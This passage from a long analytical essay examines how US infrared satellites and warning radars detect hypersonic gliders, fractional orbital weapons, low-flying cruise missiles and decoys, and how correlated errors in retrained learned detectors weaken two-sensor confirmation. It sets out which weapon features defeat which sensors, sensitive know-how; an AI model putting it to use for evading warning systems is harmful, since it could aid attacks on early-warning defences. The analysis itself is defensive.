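| Estimated minimum for detection | 20 | 6 |

The difference comes partly from the angle at which the glider flies. To get the lift that Tracy and Wright assumed, the glider must hold its nose up about 14 degrees, which tilts its top surface, the side a satellite sees, away from the oncoming air and keeps it cooler. Tracy and Wright's temperatures implied an angle of only 5.5 degrees, which would not give the glider enough lift to hold its height. Their heating formula also gave temperatures that were too high. There is good reason to prefer Candler and Leyva's figures, because their software had previously matched the readings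 from almost all of 16 temperature sensors on Space Shuttle flights to within 100 degrees.

Their correction matters less to the American system than it did in 2022, because the Space Force has since retired the Defense Support Program satellites, which they concluded could not detect the glider. They estimated that the glider would still be almost four times as bright as it needs to be for a SBIRS satellite to detect it. That margin is uncertain, because the 6-kilowatt threshold comes from a 2004 study of a hypothetical SBIRS-like system and the real sensitivity is secret. The glider also grows fainter as it slows. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) adds that current American designs fly slower and over shorter distances than the experimental glider, which keeps them cooler and less visible in the infrared.

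#### What the software makes of it

A rocket plume is bright and disappears after a few minutes, whereas a glider in flight is a faint source that keeps moving for perhaps a quarter of an hour. A detector trained on plumes might reject the glider as a false track. Retraining could correct this if the satellites had recorded enough glider flights.

A wrong prediction of the target could be more serious. Software that assumes a ballistic path would calculate where the object would fall without lift. For Tracy and Wright's glider, that could be thousands of kilometres short of the real target. For a launch from central Russia, the predicted impact might be in the Arctic Ocean. Radar software that made the same assumption would also predict an impact short of the target, and officers might take the agreement between the two predictions as confirmation.

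Both sensors could therefore misjudge where the missile is heading, although they are unlikely to both miss the launch. To correct this, engineers would have to include lift when calculating the path, as well as retrain the detectors. Even then, nobody could predict the exact target early in the glide. Tracy and Wright estimated that once a glider became too faint for a SBIRS-like sensor to see, it could still travel about 400 kilometres forwards or 200 sideways, so its possible targets would cover an area about the size of Pennsylvania. The real glider is probably fainter than they calculated, so it would disappear earlier, while moving faster, and the area would be larger.

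Radar might help at that point, although Tracy and Wright note that the layer of hot, electrically charged gas around a glider may change its radar echo. A detector trained only on cold warheads could then misclassify the glider, or mistake a fast object low in the atmosphere for falling debris. So a radar detector may also need retraining on gliders, even though launching the same glider on a new rocket would not affect the detector.

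### A weapon that behaves like a satellite

*Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025), a chart from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, defines a fractional orbital bombardment system as an ICBM that enters a low orbit and comes down on its target before completing the orbit. It can fly over the South Pole to avoid early warning systems. The agency counted no such weapons in service in 2025, but projected 60 in China and fewer than 12 in Russia by 2035.

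The Soviet Union fielded a fractional orbital weapon in 1969, the R-36-O, which analysts thought could take the southern route and so leave American radars little time to detect it, according to RUSI's *China’s New Hypersonic Capability*. China tested a newer version on 27 July 2021. According to the Pentagon's account, quoted in TWZ's *More Details On China’s Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*, an ICBM put a hypersonic glider on a fractional orbit. The glider flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world in more than 100 minutes and came down in China, close to its target. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) puts the miss at a couple of dozen miles.

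At launch, the infrared satellites would detect a large rocket heading for orbit. In the Chinese test, that rocket may have been a space launcher. TWZ's *China's Hypersonic Mystery Weapon Released Its Own Payload And Nobody Knows Why* reports that observers think China used a Long March 2C. A detector that labelled the plume "space launch" would be right about the rocket but could be wrong about its purpose.

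The northern radars would not detect the weapon if it took the southern route. A radar that had it in view would track an object moving at orbital speed on an orbital path, just like a satellite. The object would not be in the catalogue of known orbits, but a new satellite on its first orbit would be missing too. The radar label "satellite" would then agree with the infrared label "space launch", and together they would support a harmless explanation even though each sensor had measured the object correctly.

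China's foreign ministry gave that explanation, calling the flight a routine test of a reusable spacecraft, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*. An orbital weapon can look like a spacecraft until it brakes to come down. Its engine then produces a plume, but only briefly, and a short burn from a small engine would be much fainter than a launch.

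Retraining could help where there are earlier clues. A launch from a missile field is more suspicious than one from a spaceport, and an orbit too low to last is odd for a satellite. A detector could learn to give these clues more weight, but it would then raise more false alarms about real space launches. If a country used an ordinary launcher from an ordinary spaceport, the sensor data might contain no clue before the weapon began to descend, and officers would have to rely on intelligence about the payload.

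Accounts of the 2021 test don't establish that the warning system failed. The Bulletin writes that the test reportedly surprised American officials, but they may have been surprised that China had such a weapon rather than that an object was in orbit. The Pentagon later reported how far the weapon flew and for how long, so American sensors probably recorded at least part of the flight. Neither account mentions how the warning software labelled the weapon at the time.

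An orbital weapon also gives an attacker less surprise than its route suggests. A flight of 30,000 kilometres over the South Pole would take a little over an hour, about twice as long as an ordinary ICBM attack. Officers who recognised the launch as an attack would have more time than usual, although for most of it they would have only infrared evidence. According to the RUSI analysis, such weapons are less accurate than ICBMs and carry smaller warheads, and China's is a way to make retaliation more certain. A first strike with them is therefore less likely than one with ordinary missiles, but infrared satellites and radar would be less able to confirm it.

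### A cruise missile below the horizon

Russia's Burevestnik is a cruise missile designed to fly almost unlimited distances using a small nuclear reactor. *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, a May 2026 report from the Russian state news agency TASS, describes the project as in its final stage and repeats the Russian claim that the missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025. That is an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, close to the speed of an airliner.

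At that speed, friction with the air warms the missile by only about 30 degrees, whereas a glider gets many hundreds of degrees hotter than the air around it. Infrared satellites in high orbit might detect the booster that starts the flight, but they would probably receive little usable signal afterwards. If the missile flew as low as Russia says it can, early-warning radars would not detect it until it was a few tens of kilometres away. Neither the satellites nor the radars would be likely to detect it for most of its flight.

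Both detectors miss in this case, but the cause is physical. Even fully up-to-date detectors could have almost no data to work with. Repeated test flights wouldn't help much either, because these two kinds of sensor would record little for engineers to train on. The remedy would be different sensors, such as radars on aircraft, which can look down and have a far more distant horizon.

It is unclear how soon Burevestnik will matter. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reports that many Western experts doubt the missile's reliability, and that the United States blames it for a 2019 explosion that killed seven people. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports that both of the Russian aircraft that record such tests were at an Arctic airfield in August 2026, possibly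 for another one. At its speed, the missile would need more than eight hours to cover 8,000 kilometres, so it is a poor weapon for destroying American forces before they can respond, unless it stays undetected until it arrives.

### Decoys among the warheads

A ballistic missile can release decoys along with its warheads. To infrared satellites, the launch looks ordinary because the plume doesn't depend on what the missile carries. The satellites are of little use once the warheads and decoys are coasting through space, because these objects are too cool. Tracy and Wright give typical temperatures below 300 kelvin, which is about room temperature. An object at 300 kelvin radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, well outside the bands of 1.4 to 3 micrometres that their study assumes for launch detection.

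Radar then has to tell warheads from decoys without help from those satellites. With no air to slow them, a light decoy and a heavy warhead follow nearly the same path, so the radar detector has to rely on features like the strength of the echo and how it changes as the object turns. New decoys can make that detector outdated without affecting the infrared one. Retraining could help if the echoes differ, but if a decoy copies the warhead's echo closely enough, retraining won't help the detector tell them apart before they reach the atmosphere.

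Telling warheads from decoys is a central problem for missile defence, because interceptors have to hit the right objects, but it matters less for attack warning. Officers can confirm that missiles are coming without knowing which objects are warheads, though they could still misjudge the scale of the attack. If ten missiles each released one warhead and nine convincing decoys, radar might show what look like 100 incoming warheads. The infrared record of ten launches would help to correct that count, provided officers knew how many warheads each type of missile can carry.

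### How often the errors coincide

The table sets out the most likely failure in each case. The radar column refers to the large northern warning radars.

| Missile | Infrared satellites | Radar | Likely mistake | Do the errors coincide? | Would retraining help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, new booster | Bright but unfamiliar plume | Ordinary warhead after 8–10 minutes | Infrared detector mislabels or discards the launch | Seldom | Yes, for infrared |
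| Hypersonic glider | Familiar launch, then a faint moving source | Low, fast object after about 13 minutes or later | Both predict the wrong target | Not on the launch, but possibly on the target | Partly |
| Fractional orbital weapon | Plume like that of a space launcher | Nothing, or a track like a satellite's | Both suggest a harmless space flight | Often | Only if the launch or orbit gives a clue |
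| Low-flying cruise missile | Perhaps a brief booster plume | Nothing until it is very close | Neither reports an attack | Yes | Hardly |
| Ballistic, with decoys | Familiar launch | Many similar objects | Radar detector miscounts the warheads | Seldom | Partly, for radar |

The case for slow retraining is strongest for the new booster and the decoys, where the second sensor still observes something its detector was trained on. Even there, slow retraining leaves officers with a report from one sensor instead of agreement between two. The two sensors' small error rates can't be multiplied for an orbital weapon or a cruise missile, because the property that defeats one sensor also tends to defeat the other. But faster retraining would not help much with those weapons. It would help most with new boosters and somewhat with gliders, which Russia and China have already demonstrated as working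 weapons.

All of this assumes that each detector is as good as its sensor allows. Two learned detectors can also share mistakes because engineers trained them on the same simulations or labels, even where the physics of their sensors would not cause them to make the same errors.

### New satellites in low orbit

The Pentagon's main answer to gliders is the Space Development Agency's low-orbit constellation. GAO explained in its January 2026 report that traditional missiles are easy to detect and track because they have powerful boosters and follow predictable paths. Gliders manoeuvre at lower altitudes, and the Defense Department doubts that current satellites can warn of them effectively.

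That is hard to reconcile with Candler and Leyva's finding that SBIRS could detect a glider, but the two may concern different tasks. A satellite that detects a faint source may still fail to identify it or track it accurately. GAO also includes short-range gliders, which tend to be slower and cooler. Its auditors reviewed documents and interviewed officials but did not measure the sensors' performance. Tracy and Wright argue that the Defense Department has an interest in exaggerating what hypersonic weapons can do because it is asking for money to build its own.

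A satellite in low orbit can detect fainter sources because it is closer. A glider appears about 1,300 times as bright from 1,000 kilometres away as from 36,000, although satellites in low orbit are smaller and carry smaller telescopes. Several satellites can view the glider from different angles, and ground software can combine their tracks into a three-dimensional path. The software would then correct the ballistic prediction as the glider turned, without relying on radar.

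Low orbits also have drawbacks. Each satellite has a given spot in view for only about 10 minutes. GAO cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that it takes 72 satellites in low orbit to match the coverage of four in geosynchronous orbit. The satellites also move quickly over the ground, which makes it harder to separate a target from the background. A processor on board each satellite will search the images for possible missiles, form tracks and send those tracks down as standard messages. If the processor failed to recognise a new type of missile, the ground station might receive no track to examine.

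The constellation is also late. The agency buys satellites in batches called tranches, about every two years, and each satellite lasts about five years. The network needs three operational tranches, plus relay satellites and ground systems, to work fully, and the agency plans to begin launching the third tranche in 2029. GAO found that the agency had overestimated how ready some of its technology was, had no schedule for the whole system, and did not tell military commands enough about which capabilities they would get and when. The department agreed with five of GAO's six recommendations and partly agreed with the other.

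Even a complete constellation would not provide two-sensor confirmation of a glider, because the low satellites detect heat, as SBIRS does, and both reports would depend on the same physical effect. The low satellites could show officers much more precisely where the glider was heading, but officers would still have no independent confirmation until the glider came over a radar's horizon. The satellites also might not find a subsonic cruise missile, since GAO describes sensors that detect launch plumes and the heat of hypersonic flight, and a cruise missile produces neither for most of its flight.

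## Why two learned detectors can fail on the same missile

Engineers can build the same mistake into both detectors, even though there is little physical reason for both to fail on a missile with a new booster. If they train both on the same wrong description of the new missile, the retrained radar detector may reject an echo that the older version would have accepted.

Separate hardware doesn't guarantee that two detectors will make independent errors. The case for slow retraining relies on multiplying two small error rates as if the errors were independent, and *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) does the same for two separate sensing systems in a self-driving car.

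### What the two detectors can share

The Space Force has published little about how its contractors train warning detectors, so these shared causes are possible but not established for any particular system.

Both detectors may depend on the same intelligence estimate. American engineers don't have the drawings of a foreign missile, so they rely on analysts to estimate its thrust, burn time and weight. If the analysts overestimate how long the last stage burns, the simulated plume will last too long, and the simulated warhead will be going too fast when the engine stops, so its simulated radar track will also be wrong. The real missile will match neither simulation. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) includes misunderstood assumptions and requirements among the causes that can make two separate safety channels fail together.

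A shared simulator can also make both detectors fail, even if the estimate is right. A program that produces training data for both sensors would probably calculate the flight once, then use the result to calculate the plume and the radar echo. An error in the flight calculation would therefore affect both detectors, while an error in the plume calculation would affect only the infrared one.

Testing on simulated flights may not reveal the problem. Eckert (2020), in *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, a master's thesis at Auburn University, trained classifiers on simulated flight data with simulated radar noise. The best method identified every missile in the test set, but this doesn't show that real missiles fly like the simulated ones. Adding classifiers that learn from the same simulator doesn't help. Başıbüyük (2009), in *Multiple Classifier Systems for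 a Generic Missile Warner*, combined several classifiers for a device that warns aircraft of approaching missiles, and trained them all on one simulator's output. Combining classifiers can cancel mistakes that differ between them, but it can't cancel a mistake in the data they all learned from.

If one company develops both detectors, it may also use the same code to clean both sets of training data and the same rules to label them. For example, a rule that discards short tracks as noise could remove the same failed test flight from both sets.

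Two detectors last retrained on the same day can both miss a newer missile, even if they share nothing else. Suppose a missile that appeared after the retraining now accounts for a tenth of all flights. Each detector misses 1 percent of the older types and 30 percent of the new one, and within each type their misses are independent. Each then misses 3.9 percent of all flights. Multiplying those averages gives 0.15 percent as the share that both miss, but the true share is 0.91 percent, about six times as high, because most of each detector's misses are on the new missile.

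As Littlewood and Rushby explain, some cases are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the case is more likely to be hard and the other channel is more likely to fail too. In this example, the link between the detectors' failures disappears if engineers have already retrained the infrared detector and it misses only 1 percent of every missile type. The share of flights missed by both detectors is then 0.039 percent, exactly the product of their average miss rates.

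### A classifier with three possible answers

Engineers may also give both detectors the same closed list of missile types. Dichter's (2021) tool in *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, a project funded by the US Air Force, uses such a list. It identifies a rocket by comparing its height and speed with records of 122 launches, taken from the public webcasts of three manufacturers. The records cover 8 launches by manufacturer A, 14 by B and 100 by C.

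The tool stretches or compresses time to find the best match, so a rocket that follows a familiar curve more slowly than usual can still match it. The best-performing version decides the type by a vote among the three most similar launches, giving more weight to launches from rarer classes.

Dichter tested the tool 100,000 times. Each time he removed one launch from the file, took up to 30 seconds of data from its first five minutes, and had the tool classify it. The best version named the wrong manufacturer in 12.2 percent of the tests.

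That figure applies only to manufacturers already in the file. Dichter removed single launches, never all the launches of one manufacturer, so the right answer was always available. For a rocket from a fourth manufacturer, the tool would still use the three nearest launches to choose A, B or C, so it would always be wrong. Dichter found a milder form of this problem in his own data. When a launch follows an unusual path, the file contains nothing close to it, so the tool relies on distant matches and is more likely to be wrong.

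The harm this does depends on the other entries in the list. If the software labels a new ICBM as an older ICBM, officers still learn that an ICBM is in flight, though they may misjudge how many warheads it carries. If the closest entry is a space launcher, they may dismiss the launch.

Suppose the infrared and radar detectors both take their lists of possible types from the same catalogue of known missiles. If a missile isn't in the catalogue, they will both get its type wrong, whatever their sensors measure. They may give different wrong answers, which would suggest to officers that something is odd. Wrong answers that seem consistent are more dangerous, as when one detector labels an orbital weapon "space launch" and the other labels it "satellite".

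Engineers could add "unknown" to the list. Dichter's tool already gives each match a similarity score between 0 and 1, so it could return "unknown" whenever the best score is too low. Officers would then have a reason to look more closely, and engineers would know that the detector may be out of date. But the tool would also return "unknown" for unusual civilian launches, and would still match a new missile to a known space rocket if the two flew very much alike.

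### How correlation changes the odds

If one detector errs with probability a and the other with probability b, and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

P(both err) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If the two detectors' errors are independent, the probability that both fail is ab. The remaining term is what correlation adds. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets a closely related measure as the share of answers that one classifier copies from another, when it otherwise answers independently. For two detectors with the same error rate, an r of 0.1 therefore means that one in effect copies one in ten of the other's answers.

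With false-alarm rates of 1 in 1,000 each and r = 0.1, the formula gives:

0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.000999 ≈ 0.0001

The joint rate rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. If both detectors judge all 78,000 potential missile events a year, as assumed earlier, they would falsely confirm an attack about eight times a year instead of once in 13 years. That assumption probably overstates the totals, but the hundredfold increase doesn't depend on the number of events.

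For two outdated detectors that each miss 30 percent of a new missile type, an r of 0.5 gives:

0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195

| | Independent | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give a false alarm, at 0.1% each | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both miss, at 30% each | 9% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| At least one misses, at 30% each | 51% | 48.9% | 40.5% |
| Exactly one misses, at 30% each | 42% | 37.8% | 21% |

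A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that a missile escapes detection from 9 to 19.5 percent if either detector's alarm is enough, but lowers it from 51 to 40.5 percent if both detectors must agree.

If each detector misses 300 of 1,000 missiles and the misses are independent, 90 missiles escape both detectors and 420 escape just one, so 510 go unconfirmed. If the misses are correlated with r = 0.5, 195 escape both and 210 escape just one, so 405 go unconfirmed. The total falls because more of the misses are on the same missiles, even though each detector still misses 300.

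Correlated errors remove much of the protection against false alarms and much of the benefit of letting one sensor raise an alarm alone. When both detectors must agree, missiles go unconfirmed mainly because of each detector's own miss rate. Even perfectly correlated detectors would leave 30 percent of these missiles unconfirmed, and engineers can reduce that figure only by improving the detectors. American officers can act on one sensor's report, so the rise from 9 to 19.5 percent in missiles that both detectors miss matters more to them than the fall from 51 to 40.5 percent in missiles that at least one misses.

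A correlation that looks small can still cause many false confirmations when the two detectors' error rates differ. In the earlier example, a stale infrared detector errs on 5 percent of harmless events and a current radar detector errs on 0.1 percent. With r = 0.1, they falsely confirm 74 harmless events in 100,000, compared with 5 if their errors were independent and 100 if the radar were used alone. Here r cannot exceed about 0.14, because the radar makes too few errors for more overlap. At that limit, the infrared detector is wrong whenever the radar is, so it prevents none of the radar's false alarms.

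Percentages can also make correlation look harmless. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the improvement expected from independent failures that a group of programs actually achieves. For two equally good detectors, the equivalent share is 1 − r. With r = 0.1, the pair achieves 90 percent of the expected reduction in false alarms, but the remaining false alarms are a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the detectors failed independently.

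To rule out an r of 0.1 for false alarms with 95 percent confidence, the Space Force would need about 30,000 harmless events without a joint error. That is less than five months' worth, if both detectors had something to judge in every event. Ruling out an r of 0.01 would take about 270,000 events, or three and a half years' worth. Far too few flights of a new missile exist to run such a test on how often both detectors miss it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare.

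### Programs that people wrote separately

The best-known test of independence concerns software for missile defence. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The programs examined simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases.

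Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases.

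Multiplying two programs' failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. In one pair, a program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California failed in the same 323 cases and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have failed together at all in a million cases. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59, the highest possible for programs with those failure rates.

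Many other pairs never failed together, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair. This matters for attack warning, which relies on only one infrared and radar pair.

Knight and Leveson traced some joint failures to gaps in the students' mathematics. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Four students made a different mistake in comparing angles, but it made their programs fail together in only eight cases. A shared misconception can therefore make programs' failures overlap almost completely or very little, depending on the rest of each program.

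Supporters of using several program versions disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper warned that the result might not extend to other applications, and it did not claim that using several versions is useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The programs were written using different combinations of coding tools, models and programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

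But redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases. Of 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed.

The two studies disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson thought their specification was sound and blamed difficult parts of the problem. Ron and colleagues used the same specification and traced many joint failures to hard or ambiguous passages in it. Either explanation is troubling for missile warning, because the developers of both detectors could misread the same threat description or find the same missile hard to model.

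The numbers shouldn't be applied to radar and infrared, because all the programs in each study received identical input. A difficult case was therefore difficult for every program, which need not be true of a satellite and a radar. The studies show that using separate teams isn't enough to make errors independent, but they don't measure how much a different sensor would help.

### Models that learned separately

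*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports experiments on neural networks trained to recognise images such as handwritten characters and everyday objects. Even when the networks had different designs and were trained separately on different data, their errors had a correlation close to 0.60. With that correlation, two detectors that each had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would err together on about 6 harmless events in 10,000. Requiring the second detector to agree would therefore remove only about four in ten of the first detector's false alarms.

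They then gave the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, by projecting three-dimensional digits onto up to five flat images. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than separate training had, but the errors were still not independent. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

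This is the most relevant experiment for attack warning, but the evidence is still limited. Gottschalk and colleagues call their sensors toys and their results preliminary. Five projections of one digit all show its shape, whereas a missile's infrared plume and its radar echo depend on different parts of the missile at different times. Infrared and radar errors should therefore be less correlated than errors from two projections, but the experiment gives no reason to assume the correlation is zero.

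Language models provide much larger samples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent.

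When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for company and design.

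These percentages measure how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of r. Two missile detectors that can answer only "threat" or "harmless" always give the same answer when both are wrong. The language models also answered identical questions and probably learned from much of the same text. The effect of a common developer may still carry over to missile detectors, as may the warning that better detectors are not necessarily more independent. Keeping both detectors current would reduce their error rates, but it could leave the remaining errors more correlated.

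*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member when many models fail on the same questions. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. In a similar situation, an alarm that either detector can trigger would capture most of that 98.4 percent because it needs only one correct report, but a single false report would also set it off.

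### Cars with several sensors

Most of the recent evidence on machines that combine different sensors comes from self-driving cars. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats independence between sensor faults as a reasonable assumption for some isolated problems. For instance, direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance, much as cloud reflections mislead only the infrared satellites.

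According to the paper, the assumption will probably break down when software delays or corrupts the data before the car combines them, or when calibration errors misalign the sensors' measurements. Each sensor can then seem to work correctly even though the combined picture is wrong. In attack warning, a clock or position error at a ground station could make the software compare an infrared track with the wrong radar track. Retraining the detectors would not correct that error, and testing each detector separately would not reveal it.

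Other studies measure how well combined systems work with bad data. *MSC-Bench* (2025) applied 16 kinds of disturbance, including bad weather and sensor failure, to models that merge camera and laser data, and found that many depended on complete data from both sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs by disturbing the camera image in eight ways and the radar data in three. Using both sensors was not enough to make the designs robust. Disturbing the camera did more damage than disturbing the radar, largely because the designs relied mainly on the camera.

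Both studies tested models that merge data from different sensors, so they are better evidence about fused warning software than about separate infrared and radar detectors. They also disturbed the sensor data, whereas a new missile gives a clean signal that the software has not learned. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a report on a robotics competition, covers a broader range of changes. The entrants' systems were accurate on familiar data but became less reliable when the sensors, viewpoint or vehicle changed, and in practice several of these changes often occurred together. A new missile launched from a new site during a war would similarly change the target, viewing angle and background at once.

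Researchers have also built single objects that defeated a car's camera and laser sensors together.

### A second channel that does not learn

Defenders of slow retraining can accept this evidence and propose making the two detectors deliberately different. One would learn from examples, while the other would apply the laws of motion to radar measurements. The second would use no training data or list of missile types, so a new booster could not make it outdated.

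Littlewood and Rushby offer a mathematical argument for such a pair. They developed it from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor alone. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. The backup was much simpler and did not depend on software.

Call the chance that the complex channel fails when needed p_A, and the chance that the simple channel contains any dangerous design flaw p_B. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about such a flaw: if the simple channel has one, it fails every time the complex channel does. Both then fail only if the complex channel fails in this case and the simple channel has a flaw:

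P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

This multiplication doesn't require the two channels to fail independently. Whether the simple channel has a flaw doesn't depend on the case it is given, so a difficult case that defeats the complex channel doesn't make a flaw more likely. The argument doesn't apply to two learned detectors, because both certainly have some errors, and the chance that both fail depends on how often those errors coincide.

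The people assessing the system must also allow for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby give these a probability C:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100. The result is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from the shared causes. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) develops the argument for assessors who are unsure of the probabilities. An assessor who is 95 percent confident in one figure and 90 percent confident in the other can be at least 85 percent confident in the product.

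Suppose that an outdated infrared detector misses 30 percent of a new missile type, that the simple radar channel has a 1 percent chance of a flaw, and that C is 1 in 1,000. If either channel can raise the alarm, the chance that both miss the missile is at most about 0.4 percent. Two outdated learned detectors that each miss 30 percent, with a correlation of 0.5, would both miss it 19.5 percent of the time. This is a strong argument for including a channel without learning, which makes an outdated detector beside it much less dangerous.

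The simple channel, however, has to be simple enough for engineers to examine thoroughly, preferably with mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. If a test reveals a failure, they can no longer claim that the channel may be flawless, and Littlewood and Rushby say that they must replace it entirely. The claim also has to concern the right property. A radar program might be flawless at reporting every object that it has tracked for 30 seconds on a ballistic path toward North America, but that wouldn't help against a cruise missile below the horizon. Although the laws of motion don't change, an engineer's assumptions about how missiles fly can become outdated. For example, software that assumed no lift would predict the wrong target for a glider.

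The main formula also doesn't protect against false alarms, which the defenders consider the worse error. When either channel can act alone, a second channel adds its own false alarms to those of the first. If both had to agree, the same reasoning could limit false confirmations, but only if there were some chance that the simple channel never mistakes a harmless object for a missile. That is much harder to claim, as the Oregon radar's mistake over a falling rocket body in 1979 shows. Requiring agreement would also bring back the infrared detector's 30 percent miss rate.

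The simple channel's report also has to reach the people who decide. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Faults in the two main fuel computers had prevented the pumps from moving it. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warnings unless both main computers had failed, and the system still rated one of them as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had better data. Warning software that discarded a simple radar alarm whenever a learned detector detected no threat would repeat that mistake.

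The United States may already have something close to a simple channel, because the software in its warning radars appears to be largely conventional. Conventional software can be very complex, so being conventional isn't enough to satisfy Littlewood and Rushby's conditions. But conventional software isn't trained, so it has no training data in common with the infrared detector. If engineers want a learned radar detector to sort warheads from decoys, they could run it beside the conventional program and let either one report an attack to the officers.

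## How often to retrain when two sensors must agree

A learned infrared detector goes out of date even when it is paired with a conventional radar program, so someone has to decide when to replace it. Whatever the schedule, each replacement must pass testing and a trial, which limits how quickly the detector can be updated for a new missile.

### What approval involves

Under Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, changes go through review boards and configuration control boards. Hayes adds that an office called J65 certifies the satellites' data for theatre and strategic warning.

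New equipment and software then go through a trial period. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inching Closer to Real-World Operations* describes the plan for the first geosynchronous SBIRS satellite. Operators would feed its live data into the military's operational networks, and the trial would end when Strategic Command declared the satellite and its ground processing proven. Routine software releases also go through a trial, and Space Operations Command accepted one in April 2024 after it passed, according to SatNews' *SSC's SBIRS Baseline Release control authority transferred to Space Operations Command* (2024).

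Current U.S. Space Force rules allow a commander to accept a system with unresolved problems, known as liens. The accepting authority must approve each lien because it carries risk, and staff attach it to the acceptance memorandum. A decision to begin a trial cannot include liens.

Some larger changes have public dates.

| Change | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First geosynchronous SBIRS satellite and its ground software | Evaluation during the trial, 27 September to 11 October 2012; extra trial, 15 April to 17 May 2013 | Two weeks, then about a month |
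| SBIRS Block 10 ground system | Integrated test, 30 January to 17 May 2016; operational evaluation during a trial, 12 June to 30 August 2016 | Seven months from first test to last |
| FORGE infrared processing software | Contract in August 2022, acceptance in September 2025 | About 37 months |
| False Track Reduction | Won a competition in 2022, acceptance planned for early 2025 | More than two years |

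The 2012 dates come from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, and the 2013 and 2016 dates come from its later reports. According to Buckley Space Force Base, when Block 10 entered its operational evaluation, officials expected to accept it that November, more than nine months after testing began.

The times for FORGE and False Track Reduction include development. ExecutiveGov reports that the FORGE contract followed a 12-month prototype competition. McCorvey told Sodders that the prize money for False Track Reduction let her team skip the "arduous" military budget cycle, so a similar project without a prize might take longer.

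A system can also need separate approval for each of its uses. Combat Forces Command accepted the new Alaskan radar for missile warning on 4 December 2025, the day its trial ended, but the radar still needed a separate trial for space surveillance. A retrained infrared detector used for both theatre and strategic warning might likewise need approval for each.

No public figure exists for the time or cost of recertifying a detector that has been retrained but not otherwise changed. Recertification could take much less time than Block 10 did, because the hardware and most of the code would stay the same. Space Operations Command says FORGE's design allows continuous delivery of new capabilities, and an officer quoted by Space Systems Command expects "faster development timelines". Neither says whether a retrained model would still need a full trial.

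### A worked schedule

In the illustrative schedule below, engineers release a new version of each detector every 24 months and stop adding training data six months before each release to leave time for testing. Testing Block 10 took slightly longer than six months.

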